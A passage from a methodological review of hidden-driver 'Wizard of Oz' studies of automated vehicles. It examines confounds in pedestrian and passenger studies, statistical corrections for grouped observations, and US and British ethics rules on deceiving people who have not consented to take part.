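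At Nottingham, Large and colleagues found that only four of 520 pedestrians crossed behind the car. With every display, more than 80% of people kept a steady pace as they crossed. The table gives the results by display, first from the video and then from the 64 survey respondents, some of whom had seen more than one display.

| | Face | Abstract eye | Car symbol | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians on video | 276 | 74 | 71 | 99 |
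| Crossed behind the car | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average crossing time | 8.5 s | Not given | 8.0 s | 7.6 s |
| Average glance time | 2.9 s | 1.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.9 s |
| Gestured to the car | 9% | 22% | 18% | 9% |
| Survey respondents | 23 | 18 | 23 | – |
| Found the message clear | 15 | At most 3 | 14 | – |
| Felt confident of its meaning | 15 | 4 | 16 | – |
| Trusted it | 12 | 5 | 16 | – |

The abstract eye clearly did worst in the survey. According to the paper's discussion, the face had the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust, but by these counts the car symbol did slightly better on confidence and trust. The four-person gap on trust could easily be chance. Respondents' average ratings of how much they liked each display did not differ significantly.

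In the survey, 50 of 62 answers about what had mattered most in deciding whether to cross were about the car's speed, distance or position. Ten were about the display, and two were about the behaviour of other people.

*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Moore and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Their hidden-driver car drove in everyday traffic without an external display, and every pedestrian crossed in front of it. They concluded that the car's motion may be enough to signal what it will do in routine encounters. But because the study didn't test a display, it can't show whether one would have made people quicker or more at ease.

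Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017), in *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, measured crossing decisions more finely, using the critical gap, which is the smallest gap in front of the car that a person would accept for crossing. In the Dutch closed-road experiment, where the passenger drove with a joystick, the 24 participants met a traditional car and versions of the supposedly automated one, in which the fake driver read a newspaper or the car carried "self-driving" signs. Neither the critical gap nor reported stress differed significantly between the versions, although most participants said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them.

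This result rules out only large effects. A study in which 24 people each experience both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (measured on the differences within each person) and will miss most smaller ones. Only about half the participants thought the car ever drove itself, which would have made any effect smaller and harder to detect.

People's reactions seemed to depend on the place in a hidden-driver study that Currano, Park and colleagues ran in Mexico and published in 2018 as *Vamos!*. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, some pedestrians in Mexico City nudged their friends towards the car or walked directly in front of it. People in Colima, a more rural area, were more wary and more likely to let the car pass first. The article gives no counts, so the size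 of the difference is unclear.

*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore and colleagues, 2020) describes how a few people in on-road hidden-driver studies harassed the car, in ways that ranged from playful to aggressive. The paper calls this "griefing", a word for harassment in online games. The disguise alone doesn't explain such hostility, since the paper also cites a 2018 news report from Arizona about a slashed tyre and a pointed gun, both involving Waymo's vans. But we can't tell from a collection of striking incidents how often people behave this way.

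### Novelty

Some Nottingham pedestrians stopped in the middle of the road to photograph the car. In another study, Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute disguised a driver as the seat of a van (Business Insider, *Ford conducted a weird experiment with a fake driverless car*). International Business Times reported that people looked bewildered and several stopped to take pictures. Few people photograph a type of car they see every day, so looking times from these studies are probably longer than they would be in a city where automated cars are common.

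The group behind several of these studies began in the San Francisco Bay Area but, according to The Drive, found that residents there were used to automated vehicles and moved on to other countries, looking for people to whom the car would be new. Its later results therefore describe early encounters. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed US residents who encounter driverless vehicles on public roads, and the title suggests that such encounters can become ordinary.

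Large and colleagues point out that novelty affected all four of their conditions. This helps when comparing the displays but doesn't remove the problem, because a smiling face on a bonnet is itself a novelty, perhaps a greater one than a strip of lights. The face drew one second more glance time than the blank display, and that difference may shrink as people get used to it.

A team could measure the effect of novelty by driving the disguised car at one site for two weeks with the display off, then starting the comparison and reporting the results day by day. If looking times are still falling at the end, the last day's figure is a better guide to everyday behaviour than the average. A longer study exposes more people to the deception, so a team that only wants to know how novelty affects responses to displays should first consider VR, where it can invite the same people back. *Longitudinal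 Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of displays over time, in the United States and Germany, using VR and a web browser.

### Repeated encounters with the same car

Staying longer means more people meet the car several times, and if it always gives way, they learn to expect that. The Delft cyclists passed the same car eight times, on average about two and a quarter minutes apart within each session. The participants in the Toyota car park met theirs 20 times. By the last runs, these participants know far more about this particular car than a passer-by would.

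It also happens in field studies. The Nottingham car drove laps on paths that students use every day. One respondent who had seen the car before and did not trust it to stop "was curious to see if it would stop or not", and so was testing the car as well as crossing the road.

A team can randomise the order of conditions for recruited participants and analyse each person's first encounter separately. The closed-road experiment in the Netherlands showed participants each of 20 scenarios once, in random order, which prevents practice from favouring any one version of the car. Interviewers can ask passers-by whether they have encountered the car before, so that the team can report first encounters separately from later ones.

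Novelty strongly affects how people react in their first encounters, and by the time it fades, this learning has begun to affect their reactions instead. A team has to decide which period it wants to predict, such as the first week of a taxi service or its third year, and choose its encounters to match.

### Attention drawn by the props and the research team

Sensors and lettering can change what people think of a car, as well as draw attention to it. *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* reports interviews with 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's automated cars. Those who thought well of Uber's brand tended to trust the cars more. The word "Stanford" on a car door at Stanford may have had a similar effect.

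The staff can attract as much attention as the car. At Nottingham, the spotters wore high-visibility jackets, so people may have thought that something unusual was going on and that someone was in charge of safety. This could make them look longer and cross more confidently. The spotters wore the jackets during every display, so the jackets can't easily explain differences between displays, but they may have raised the share of people who trusted the car to stop.

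A team should run the car both with and without its props, and keep its interviewers round a corner until people have finished crossing. Anyone who must stand at the kerb for safety can wear ordinary clothes, unless the road authority requires a safety jacket.

### A human driving style

Moore and colleagues and the Nottingham survey both suggest that pedestrians mainly judge a car by its motion. In a hidden-driver study, a human produces that motion, so the stronger this evidence is, the less the study can reveal about how pedestrians would respond to an automated vehicle that moves differently.

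At Stanford, 12 of the 13 interviewees who described the driving used words such as "safe" and "smooth". Of the 22 who said whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said yes and one said no, comparing it to an "insecure driver". But the interviewees were judging how the hidden driver drove. A real automated car might stop further back, wait longer before moving off, or brake for someone who doesn't intend to cross, and any of these could confuse people who had no trouble with the Stanford car.

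The best remedy is to train the hidden driver to imitate a real automated vehicle. A team can film automated cars approaching a crossing in a city where they operate, extract their speed and stopping position from the video, and teach the driver to reproduce a typical approach. If that is impossible, the team can test two clearly different driving styles. If one display works better than another with both styles, the result is less likely to depend on how the driver drives.

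### Low speeds

Many of these cars moved slowly, for good safety reasons. The car in the Toyota car park averaged about 4 km/h, and the Delft car approached the cyclists at about 10 km/h. Even on public roads, the Ford van averaged 12 mph (19 km/h), presumably including stops, over 1,800 miles and 150 hours.

A car's speed affects how much the sight of the driver's seat can influence a pedestrian's reaction. Suppose a pedestrian can see whether someone is at the wheel only when the car is within 20 metres. The table shows how long a car takes to cover that distance at a steady speed, and how far from the crossing it has to start braking gently, at 2 m/s².

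| Speed | Time to cover the last 20 m | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h | 18 s | 0.3 m |
| 10 km/h | 7.2 s | 1.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.4 s | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 s | 48 m |

At 10 km/h, the pedestrian has several seconds to look at the driver's seat before the car needs to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h must start slowing long before anyone can see inside it if it is going to stop gently, so the pedestrian can judge from its speed alone whether it will stop. Studies at low speeds therefore probably overstate how much an empty driver's seat would matter on faster roads. They may also understate fear, because a mistake in front of a slow car is less likely to cause serious injury.

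A team should limit its conclusions to places where cars move at the speed it tested, such as car parks and campus roads. It should study reactions to faster cars in VR rather than drive a disguised car faster among passers-by.

### Campus settings

Much of the evidence comes from students. At Nottingham, 42 of the 64 survey respondents were aged 18 to 24. In the Delft study by Berge and colleagues, the average age was 32, and 36 of the 37 cyclists had a bachelor's or master's degree. Very few people in either sample were over 65, and older people may walk more slowly, have more trouble seeing into a car or be less inclined to experiment with one.

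Campus traffic is also unusual because drivers expect crowds between lectures, speed limits are low, and unfamiliar vehicles are often someone's project. Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledged that people at a university in Silicon Valley may be particularly aware of automation, and suggested repeating the study elsewhere. The contrast between Mexico City and Colima suggests that location can affect reactions even within one country.

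The team would learn more from adding one site off campus than from spending several more days on campus. A crossing outside a supermarket or a health centre would bring in older people and parents with children. The team should publish the results for each site separately, because an average over a campus and a high street would not accurately describe either place.

### People who choose to answer

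Interviews can misrepresent what people did as well as what they believed. Of the 43 Nottingham respondents who had been waiting to cross, six (14%) said they had crossed behind the car, taken another route or changed their minds. On the video, four people out of 520 (0.8%) crossed behind the car. Large and colleagues suggest that two of the six are missing from the video data because they did not cross at all. Adding two people to the video count would still put avoidance at only about 1%, so the survey alone would have overestimated it more than tenfold.

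Much of the gap probably arose because the spotters favored people who had reacted noticeably. Teams should therefore use video of everyone to measure how often people cross, wait or detour, and use interviews to learn why. If six people say they avoided the car, their explanations are valuable even though their share of the sample is a poor measure of how common avoidance is.

### Groups influence one another

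People who cross together watch each other as well as the car. In a Dutch field study of 130 people, Li and colleagues found that this changed how long people looked at the car. Compared with people walking alone, groups looked longer at the hidden-driver car and more briefly at a normal one. A plausible explanation is that friends point out a strange car to each other but leave it to one person to watch an ordinary one.

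Because of this reversal, the average effect of hiding the driver depends on how many passers-by are in groups. Suppose hiding the driver makes people alone look for 0.2 seconds longer and people in groups 1.5 seconds longer. With the same car, a team would measure an average increase of 1.24 seconds at lunchtime, when 80% of people are in groups, and 0.46 seconds early in the morning, when 20% are. Researchers should therefore report results separately for groups and for people alone.

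Groups also reduce the amount of information in a sample. If one person steps into the road and three friends follow without looking, the video shows four people crossing but only one decision. Statisticians describe this with the within-group correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if companions behave no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all do the same thing. For *n* people in groups of average size *m*, the effective sample size is roughly:

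*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Large and colleagues do not report group sizes or the correlation within groups, so any correction for Nottingham has to assume both. With groups of 2.5 people and a correlation of 0.4, the divisor is 1 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.6, and 520 people provide about as much information as 325 independent people. Uneven group sizes reduce the effective sample further. If half the groups have one person and half have four, the average size is still 2.5, but most people are in the larger groups, so the divisor rises to 1.96 and the effective sample falls to about 265.

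The same assumption changes one of the Nottingham results. The paper reports that crossing time differed between displays (*p* = 0.041), as did glance time (*p* < 0.001). The tests used 214 crossing times and 283 glance times, and the paper doesn't explain how these numbers relate to the 520 pedestrians. If companions were counted separately, a rough correction is to divide each test statistic by 1.6. The *p*-value for crossing time then rises to about 0.16, which is no longer significant, while the one for glance time rises only to about 0.02. The finding that pedestrians looked longer at the face is therefore better supported than the finding that they crossed more slowly. Crowds were also larger during the laps with the face, which could explain some of the slower crossing.

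Strangers who meet the car on the same lap see the same approach in the same light, so their reactions may also be correlated. If the team ran each display in one block per day, the study had only 12 blocks, with an average of about 43 people in each. Even a correlation of 0.02 within a block would then give a divisor of 1 + 42.3 × 0.02 = 1.85, which is larger than the divisor for the assumed groups of friends.

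Switching displays at random after every lap would largely solve the problem of blocks. The simplest solution for groups is to analyse only the first person in each group to step into the road. A multilevel model, which estimates how alike people in the same group or lap are, keeps everyone in the analysis. The Nottingham researchers noted on the video whether each person was alone, with companions or in a chance cluster of strangers, so they could probably do part of this with their existing data.

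### Real traffic and real stakes

Defenders of the method reply that the alternatives are even less realistic, since a pedestrian in a virtual-reality headset has no real journey to make and can't be hurt. Large and colleagues add that field studies reveal behaviour nobody thought to simulate, such as people blocking one another's view of a display.

Virtual reality may roughly reproduce how pedestrians usually behave but misrepresent their dangerous mistakes. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), participants successfully crossed in front of the simulated car in about 82% of attempts, and the paper notes that most people had also crossed in front of a seemingly automated car in an earlier field study. The clearest difference from real streets was in collisions. Four of the 263 attempts ended with the car hitting the participant,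 a far higher rate than pedestrians face in real traffic.

Hidden-driver studies offer real stakes only if people cross in front of the car. Izquierdo and colleagues criticise one study in which pedestrians never did, which removed the risk that was supposed to make it realistic. The argument that the stakes are real is strongest for studies in ordinary traffic, where people have their own reasons to hurry and something to lose. But real traffic doesn't resolve the objections about novelty, props or human driving, because it doesn't make a staged car any more like an automated one.

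### Which findings are likely to carry over

A difference between two conditions is more likely to carry over to real automated vehicles than an absolute rate. If novelty, a campus setting and visible staff together raise the share of people who trust the car by 15 percentage points in both conditions, each rate is 15 points too high, but the difference between them is correct. For the errors to cancel, the hidden driver has to drive the same way in both conditions, and similar people have to encounter each version of the car.

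The errors don't always cancel. Novelty may favour the more striking display, as the face at Nottingham shows. Crossing rates also can't reveal a difference between displays when they are already near 0% or 100%. When 516 of 520 people cross in front of a car that gives way to everyone, no display can raise the crossing rate noticeably. A team comparing displays there has to measure something else, such as how soon people start to cross.

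| Finding | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| People looked at the face longer than at a blank display | A large face on the bonnet probably attracts more looks, but the extra time may shrink |
| 37 of 43 survey respondents trusted the car to stop | Little about how many people would trust an automated car |
| All pedestrians crossed in front of a car without a display | People can manage routine crossings by the car's motion, if it moves much as this one did |
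| Groups looked longer than people alone at the disguised car, and less at a normal one | The direction may hold where automated cars are rare, and could change as they become common |
| Signs and a distracted driver did not significantly change the critical gap | Very large effects are unlikely at that site, but moderate ones remain possible |

A team in a city with driverless taxis can directly test whether the absolute rates it measures with a disguised car match those for real automated vehicles. It can film a crossing the taxis use, drive the disguised car through it at the same times of day, and compare how often people wait, how long they look and how soon they step out. If the figures are close when the vehicles approach in similar ways, this is the best available evidence that the disguise and the driving are good enough, and the team could use the car with more confidence in a city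 without driverless taxis. If the figures differ, the difference gives a rough idea of how far to trust the rates measured in that second city.

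## Running the study with passengers in the car

The disguise in a hidden-driver car has to hold up for longer and at closer range with passengers than with pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car for a few seconds, but a passenger may sit in it for 20 minutes or more, feeling every brake and turn, and may hear a cough or the click of an indicator behind the partition. However, the team can brief passengers before the ride and tell them afterwards that a person was driving.

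### Ways to hide the driver inside the car

Stanford's real-road simulator had a partition between the driver and the passenger. *The RRADS platform* describes how the team used the simulator to evaluate three prototypes, each with a different group of passengers, and interviewed everyone at length before and after the ride. Its successor, Marionette, added a false steering wheel that participants could handle, according to *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). A false wheel lets researchers study people who expect to take over the driving. But the team has to decide beforehand how the car will respond when someone turns the wheel, because a car that ignores it reveals the deception.

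Detjen, Pfleging and Schneegass (2020), in *A Wizard of Oz Field Study to Understand Non-Driving-Related Activities*, hid the driver of a people carrier behind a large screen and monitored which activities passengers chose during the ride. Meurer, Pakusch and colleagues (2020), in *A Wizard of Oz Study on Passengers' Experiences of a Robo-Taxi Service*, hid the driver behind a curtain. Ten people could use the simulated taxi for a week, and the team filmed 33 rides. They drew four themes for designing such a service from these rides, covering the trip from hailing the taxi to getting out. A study this small can reveal problems but can't show how common they are.

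The driver in the curtained taxi also acted as its voice assistant. Passengers said a wake word, and the driver answered as a commercial assistant would. Improvising answers while driving in traffic is an avoidable distraction. Piechnik, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Technical setup of a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle for on-road AI data collection*, describe software that lets an experimenter choose prepared replies on a tablet, so a second researcher could answer passengers instead.

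In one research team's vehicle, a Volkswagen Caddy, the wizard (the hidden driver) sits in the back behind mirrored glass. The participant sits at the front left, and a safety driver at the front right has pedals and a steering wheel. The participant can drive, then press a button to hand over to the supposed automation. This arrangement suits studies in which participants share the driving with the automation, and the safety driver can correct mistakes by the participant or the wizard.

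Ma and colleagues needed no partition for their 16 blind and low-vision passengers in Australia. The driver simply did not speak to them.

### What passengers in Delft believed

*Use of travel time in a shared automated vehicle* (Öztürker, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether passengers believe the disguise. In late 2022, the team took 104 people through Delft in a Nissan van, one at a time. A wall enclosed the passenger compartment, and three screens showed the view ahead and to the sides. Each passenger took two rides of about 20 minutes, working on one and reading or using a phone on the other. The team introduced the driver as a "safety driver" overseeing the vehicle.

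The interviewers first tried to find out what passengers believed without asking them directly. At the end, they revealed that the van had a human driver and asked passengers what they had thought. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of people.

| | Believed | Unclear or unsure | Did not believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified from interviews before the disclosure | 61 | 41 | 2 |
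| Passengers' own account after the disclosure | 77 | 19 | 8 |

The paper's headline figure of 74% comes from the second row. The Wilson formula gives a range of 65% to 82%, which covers only sampling error. Passengers were answering researchers who had just admitted to deceiving them, so some may have said they were fooled just to be polite, and others may have claimed they had known all along. The first row avoids this problem, but passengers who never raised the subject were hard to classify. A direct question just before the disclosure, such as "Who or what was driving?", would have given a more reliable figure.

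The partition, screens, cameras and safety driver made some passengers suspicious, but the driving apparently did not. Most passengers noticed little or no difference between the van's driving and a human's, yet most believed the van was automated.

Passengers may therefore believe that a human's driving is automated, but their comfort still depends on how that person drives. For this reason, Deng (2026) studies people who use real robotaxis. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people think aloud during their first robotaxi rides.

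### The Dortmund shuttle

*A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research* (Dargahi Nobari, Motal and colleagues, October 2026) presents a vehicle that carries a group. The electric shuttle at TU Dortmund University is almost seven metres long, has nine passenger seats and runs as public transport on a fixed route. A wall with a closed door separates the passengers from the driver. The wall also blocks the view through the windscreen, so three monitors on it show the road ahead live. Cameras replace the driver's side mirrors, and another lets the driver see the passengers.

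Only the shuttle's driving is faked. Depth cameras, laser scanners and a thermal camera monitor the cabin, and software analyses what they record. Two seats also have a radar that measures heartbeat and breathing. Researchers can use this equipment to test, for example, whether software can recognise a passenger in distress, even though the shuttle doesn't steer itself.

The team tells passengers as they board that a driver is present, but they can neither see nor talk to the driver during the ride. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues assert that passengers soon think "the vehicle ends at the partition", but they report no interviews, questionnaire results or numbers. Even if the claim is true, a passenger could lose track of the space behind the partition and still remember that someone is driving.

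The two passenger studies in the paper can't show whether passengers would detect a hidden driver or forget about one, because neither study had a hidden driver. Both took place in a laboratory, in a stationary copy of the cabin with no driver's compartment.

In one study, four people tested contactless measurement of heart and breathing rates. When they sat calmly, the average error was at most 0.88 breaths and 2.11 heartbeats per minute. In the other, 16 people experienced simulated emergencies alone or with actors posing as passengers. Their feelings varied with the event and the company. However, the accompanied rides showed city traffic while the solo rides used for comparison showed country roads, so the traffic could explain part of the difference between them.

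One participant found the simulation highly realistic, and another questioned whether it would match a real shuttle journey. The team acknowledges that it did not directly measure how automated the ride seemed. The paper shows that the team has built a shuttle and a matching laboratory for such studies, but not that passengers who know about the driver come to feel that the shuttle drives itself. The team plans to run equivalent studies in both, and could ask passengers on the moving shuttle how automated the ride seemed.

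### Whether passengers need to be deceived

| Study | What the team told people about the human driver | Evidence of belief or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford simulator | A licensed driver is operating the car (consent form) | Several passengers who had not read the form closely believed it was fully autonomous |
| Delft van | A safety driver is overseeing the vehicle | 74% said afterwards that they had believed it was automated |
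| Virginia Tech car | An experimenter in the back can take control or "augment the automation" | 2 of 34 intervened when the car braked or swerved |
| Dortmund shuttle | A driver is on board | No measurement |

In the Virginia Tech study, *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023), participants sat in the driver's seat of a Ford Edge while the wizard steered from the back and cruise control managed the speed. After about two hours on public roads, they moved to a test track, where the car braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Few participants intervened. They may have trusted the automation, but they may also have been relying on the person behind them, who they knew had a second set of controls.

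The same doubt applies in Delft, where many passengers could not say whether the automation or the safety driver made them feel safe. Telling people that a human is supervising makes the briefing more honest and the ride less frightening, but the team then measures trust in a supervised vehicle and can't assume that the same people would ride in one without a human supervisor.

Comparing these studies can't show how much the briefing itself affects belief, because the vehicles, passengers' tasks and questions also differed, and the studies took place years apart.

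The Delft study offers a more useful comparison between passengers who believed the disguise and those who didn't, because everyone had the same briefing and took the same rides. Öztürker and colleagues asked passengers to choose between imaginary trips by automated vehicle, car, public transport and bicycle, with different times and prices. From these choices, they estimated that passengers would pay €17.00 to save an hour of travel in the automated vehicle, falling to €14.40 after the rides if they could work on the way. Whether passengers had believed the disguise made no significant difference to how they weighed time against money, but it did affect some other preferences. After the rides, people over 50 favoured the automated vehicle, but less strongly if they had believed the disguise.

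This suggests that a study of travel time could do without the deception, but the evidence is weak. Only 27 passengers were unsure or disbelieving. A simple comparison of averages between groups of 77 and 27 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so a moderate effect could easily be missed. Believers and doubters may also have differed before they got into the van.

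A team could settle the question by telling a random half of its passengers that a human is driving and the rest that the vehicle is automated. *In the passenger seat* used a related design in a simulator, where 50 people experienced identical manoeuvres in an automated drive and a drive with a human driver. The road study would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

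Until someone runs this test, the case for deception depends on the research question. Passengers can judge whether a screen is readable, or whether they can type in a moving van, while knowing that a human is driving. Researchers who want to know whether people would trust the vehicle in an emergency have a stronger reason to hide this from passengers. In some places, they could instead use a shuttle that really is automated. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues describe an earlier study by Distler and colleagues in which passengers rode in such a shuttle while its supervisor posed as another passenger. But these shuttles are slow. Those in three studies that Dargahi Nobari and colleagues review had top speeds of 18 to 25 km/h, whereas the Delft route included a road with an 80 km/h limit.

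### Consent before the ride and disclosure after it

A team that hides who is driving can still tell passengers everything else that might affect their decision to take part. This includes the route, the length of the ride, the cameras, the risk of motion sickness and the presence of a qualified person who can stop the vehicle. The team should brief passengers aloud as well as in writing, since several Stanford passengers misunderstood the form. If the team tells passengers about the driver, it can ask them to say in their own words who will be driving.

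People boarding a shuttle to get somewhere need more protection than volunteers who have booked a session. Someone who learns about the research only when boarding may feel unable to refuse if the next bus is an hour away. The team should offer another way to travel, or a ride without recording. Cabin cameras film the whole group, so if one passenger refuses, the team may have to switch them off for everyone.

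Passengers also need a way to stop the ride. The Delft van had an emergency button beside the seat. A passenger who presses it can't see the driver through the wall and needs to know that someone has noticed, so the driver should answer at once in their own voice, even though this ends the illusion.

Öztürker and colleagues revealed the human driver at the end of each 90-minute session. Before the first survey, participants had signed a consent form that forbade them to discuss the set-up until the study was over. This kept later passengers from learning about the driver, but such a clause should expressly allow people to talk to their family, a doctor or the ethics committee.

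The disclosure also has to correct what passengers learned from the ride. In the Delft study, their average trust that a system could drive without their help rose from 5.07 out of 7 before the rides to 5.76 after the second ride, when they had not yet been given the disclosure. That increase was a response to careful human driving. The team should tell passengers plainly that their ride is no evidence that automated vehicles are safe, then ask again whether it may keep their data.

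Britten and colleagues told participants straight after the evasive manoeuvre that it had been planned. In describing the procedure, they do not mention telling participants that a human had been steering. A debriefing should cover both points.

### Motion sickness

In Delft, 18% of passengers said beforehand that they were prone to motion sickness. During the rides, 26% felt at least slightly sick while working and 31% during leisure activities. Two people felt extremely sick on the work ride and three on the leisure ride. Looking down at a laptop or phone can make passengers sick in any car, but a partition may make it worse by replacing the windows with video. If the picture lags, passengers feel a turn before they see it. A team can measure the lag by holding a running stopwatch in front of the outside camera and photographing the stopwatch and the monitor in one shot.

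Piechnik and colleagues propose asking passengers to rate their discomfort on an 11-point scale at fixed intervals during the ride. The team should end the ride when someone reports nausea, without waiting for them to press a button. Ma and colleagues excluded people with chronic motion sickness, which protects those people but also makes a vehicle seem more comfortable than the general public would find it.

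### Cameras that film the street

Passengers' consent to being filmed doesn't cover the people outside. Ma and colleagues had a camera facing the road, and the Virginia Tech car continuously filmed the road ahead and behind. The Dortmund shuttle has six ordinary cameras on the outside, along with four laser scanners and a thermal camera aimed at the entrance. Its computers can store almost 15 hours of data from all its sensors.

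If researchers study only the passengers, the people in this footage are incidental bystanders. But the Dortmund team also wants to predict what pedestrians and cyclists will do. If it analyses their movements for this purpose, they become participants without knowing it, even though the hidden driver was meant to deceive only people inside the shuttle. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues leave privacy and data protection to each study's protocol.

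A team can avoid much of this filming, even where the law permits it. Monitors that replace the windscreen need only a live picture, so the team doesn't have to record it. To find out why a passenger looked up, the team can often log the car's speed and position and have a researcher note events such as "cyclist ahead". If it needs video, a low-resolution camera may show the cyclist without making their face recognisable.

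## Deceiving people who have not agreed to take part

Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian who meets the car at a crossing has no chance to refuse to take part in a hidden-driver study. Before a team can stage that encounter, an ethics board has to decide whether the pedestrian is a research subject, whether staging the encounter is more than observation, whether the risk is minimal, and whether the team may go ahead without consent.

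The US rules on these points are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), or 45 CFR 46. They govern research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates, and many American universities apply them more widely. Ethics boards called institutional review boards (IRBs) enforce them. Institutions generally had to follow the present version from January 2019, so an earlier version applied to the Stanford study.

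### Whether a pedestrian is a research subject

Under the US rules, people become human subjects if an investigator obtains information about them through an intervention or interaction and uses or analyses it, or if an investigator obtains private information that identifies them. Behaviour on a street is rarely private in this sense, because people there can't reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording.

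A team that only films pedestrians around real driverless taxis may have no human subjects in the legal sense. A hidden-driver team does have them, because manipulating someone's environment for research counts as an intervention. If the team provokes a person's reaction and analyses it, that person is a subject even if their face is blurred and nobody could identify them.

Calling a car that obeys the traffic rules an ordinary part of the street is a weak defence of the Stanford study, because a coordinator timed the car to meet each pedestrian. The defence is somewhat stronger for a car that only drives laps, but even then the driver wears the costume only for the research. An incidental bystander is probably not a subject under these rules, though data-protection law may still apply.

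### Why the likeliest exemptions fail

Some research with human subjects is exempt from most of the requirements. One exemption covers research that "only includes interactions" such as surveys, interviews and the observation of public behaviour, including on video. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions:

- the records do not readily identify anyone;
- disclosure of the responses would not expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation;
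- an IRB has carried out a limited review of the privacy safeguards.

A hidden-driver study could easily meet one of these conditions, but it still isn't exempt, because the word "only" excludes interventions and staging the car is an intervention. The roadside interviews would qualify by themselves, but a study is exempt only if every part that involves human subjects is exempt.

Another exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone. A ten-second encounter with a car that gives way fits this description well. But the subjects must be adults who have agreed in advance to take part and to any deception about the study's nature or purpose, so the exemption does not cover passers-by who have agreed to neither.

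An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) considered a very similar case, in which researchers film pedestrians while altering the timing of a Walk/Don't Walk signal (HHS, 2017). The committee concluded that this exemption would not cover the study unless the pedestrians had agreed beforehand. Altering a signal may be riskier than driving a disguised car that gives way, but the committee objected to the lack of agreement, which is the same in both cases.

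An IRB therefore has to review the study. If the risk is minimal and the type of research is on an official list, a single experienced member can approve the study, but only the full board can reject it.

### The conditions for waiving consent

An IRB can waive consent if it finds, and documents, that the study meets all five conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Condition | What a hidden-driver team has to show |
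|---|---|
| The risk is no more than minimal | Meeting the car is no more dangerous or unpleasant than ordinary life |
| The research is not practicable without the waiver | People who know they are in a study could not answer the question |
| Any identifiable information has to be identifiable | The team needs recognisable footage, and for how long |
| The waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare | People lose nothing they are entitled to |
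| People receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate | The team has a workable debriefing plan |

Risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Crossing in front of a car that gives way is part of daily life, but it is less ordinary for the driver to be looking through fabric, so the team should show the board what the wizard can see and how the wizard performed in practice emergency stops. Rothenbücher and colleagues mention that researchers had used similar field methods with robotic rubbish bins and furniture. Staging a robot in a public square is as much an intervention as staging a car, but a slow, light bin is much less likely to injure anyone.

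Whether the risk is minimal can depend on how the car is driven. A board could reasonably have judged it minimal for the conservative driving on the first day at Stanford. The late stops and restarts on the second day are much harder to defend as minimal risk, although Stanford's Research Compliance Office approved the study's procedures. Some motorists drive like this, but pedestrians don't ordinarily meet a driver who does it deliberately to see how they react.

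Whether a study meets the practicability condition depends on its research question. A study of whether people understand a new symbol doesn't need a waiver, because researchers can test that with recruited participants, but a study of whether hurried commuters notice the symbol may need one.

A team that interviews pedestrians after they cross needs a waiver of consent for the encounter and consent for the interview. The rules require consent before the research involves a person, so consent given afterwards does not cover the encounter. If the risk is minimal, the board can usually let interviewers ask for consent aloud, without a signature.

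The board needs to know if a motorist brakes suddenly while staring at the seemingly empty driver's seat, even though the motorist may not be a subject. Institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". A team should treat a near miss with an uninvolved cyclist as such a problem.

### Children and adults who cannot consent

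On an open street, some of the people who meet the car will be children. For research that HHS conducts or supports, the exemption for benign interventions excludes children. The exemption for public behaviour covers children only when the investigators take no part in the activity they are observing, and a hidden driver takes part. The board normally has to ensure that parents give permission and that children who are old enough agree. It can waive both requirements under the same conditions that allow it to waive consent for adults.

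Even if the law allows a waiver, the team will find it harder to show that the risk is minimal for children than for adults. A child may misjudge the car's speed or run up to the window to look for the driver. A child who learns that a car with no visible driver always stops may also step in front of one that is really driverless. Leaving children out of the analysis protects their privacy, but they will still encounter the car. The team should avoid routes to school at the start and end of the school day, and its interviewers should approach only adults. If a family stops to ask about the car, the interviewer should make sure the child also understands that someone was driving.

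A hidden driver can't tell which adults have dementia, are drunk or are in distress. The rules require additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to undue influence, and a team should apply the same principle to people who are easily confused or frightened. Protecting these people conflicts with the need for a more varied sample, since a site such as a health centre would add variety but also bring in more people who are ill or anxious. A team that works there should drive as cautiously as possible and add a spotter who can explain the car immediately.

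### The American and British psychological codes

Psychologists must also follow professional codes. The table compares the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) with the British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics*.

| | American code | British code |
|---|---|---|
| Observing people in public without consent | Acceptable if it is unlikely to cause distress or harm and the team protects confidentiality | Acceptable where people would expect strangers to observe them |
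| Deceiving people | Acceptable if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible | Depends mainly on how people are likely to react when they find out |
| Explaining the deception | As early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection | At the earliest opportunity |

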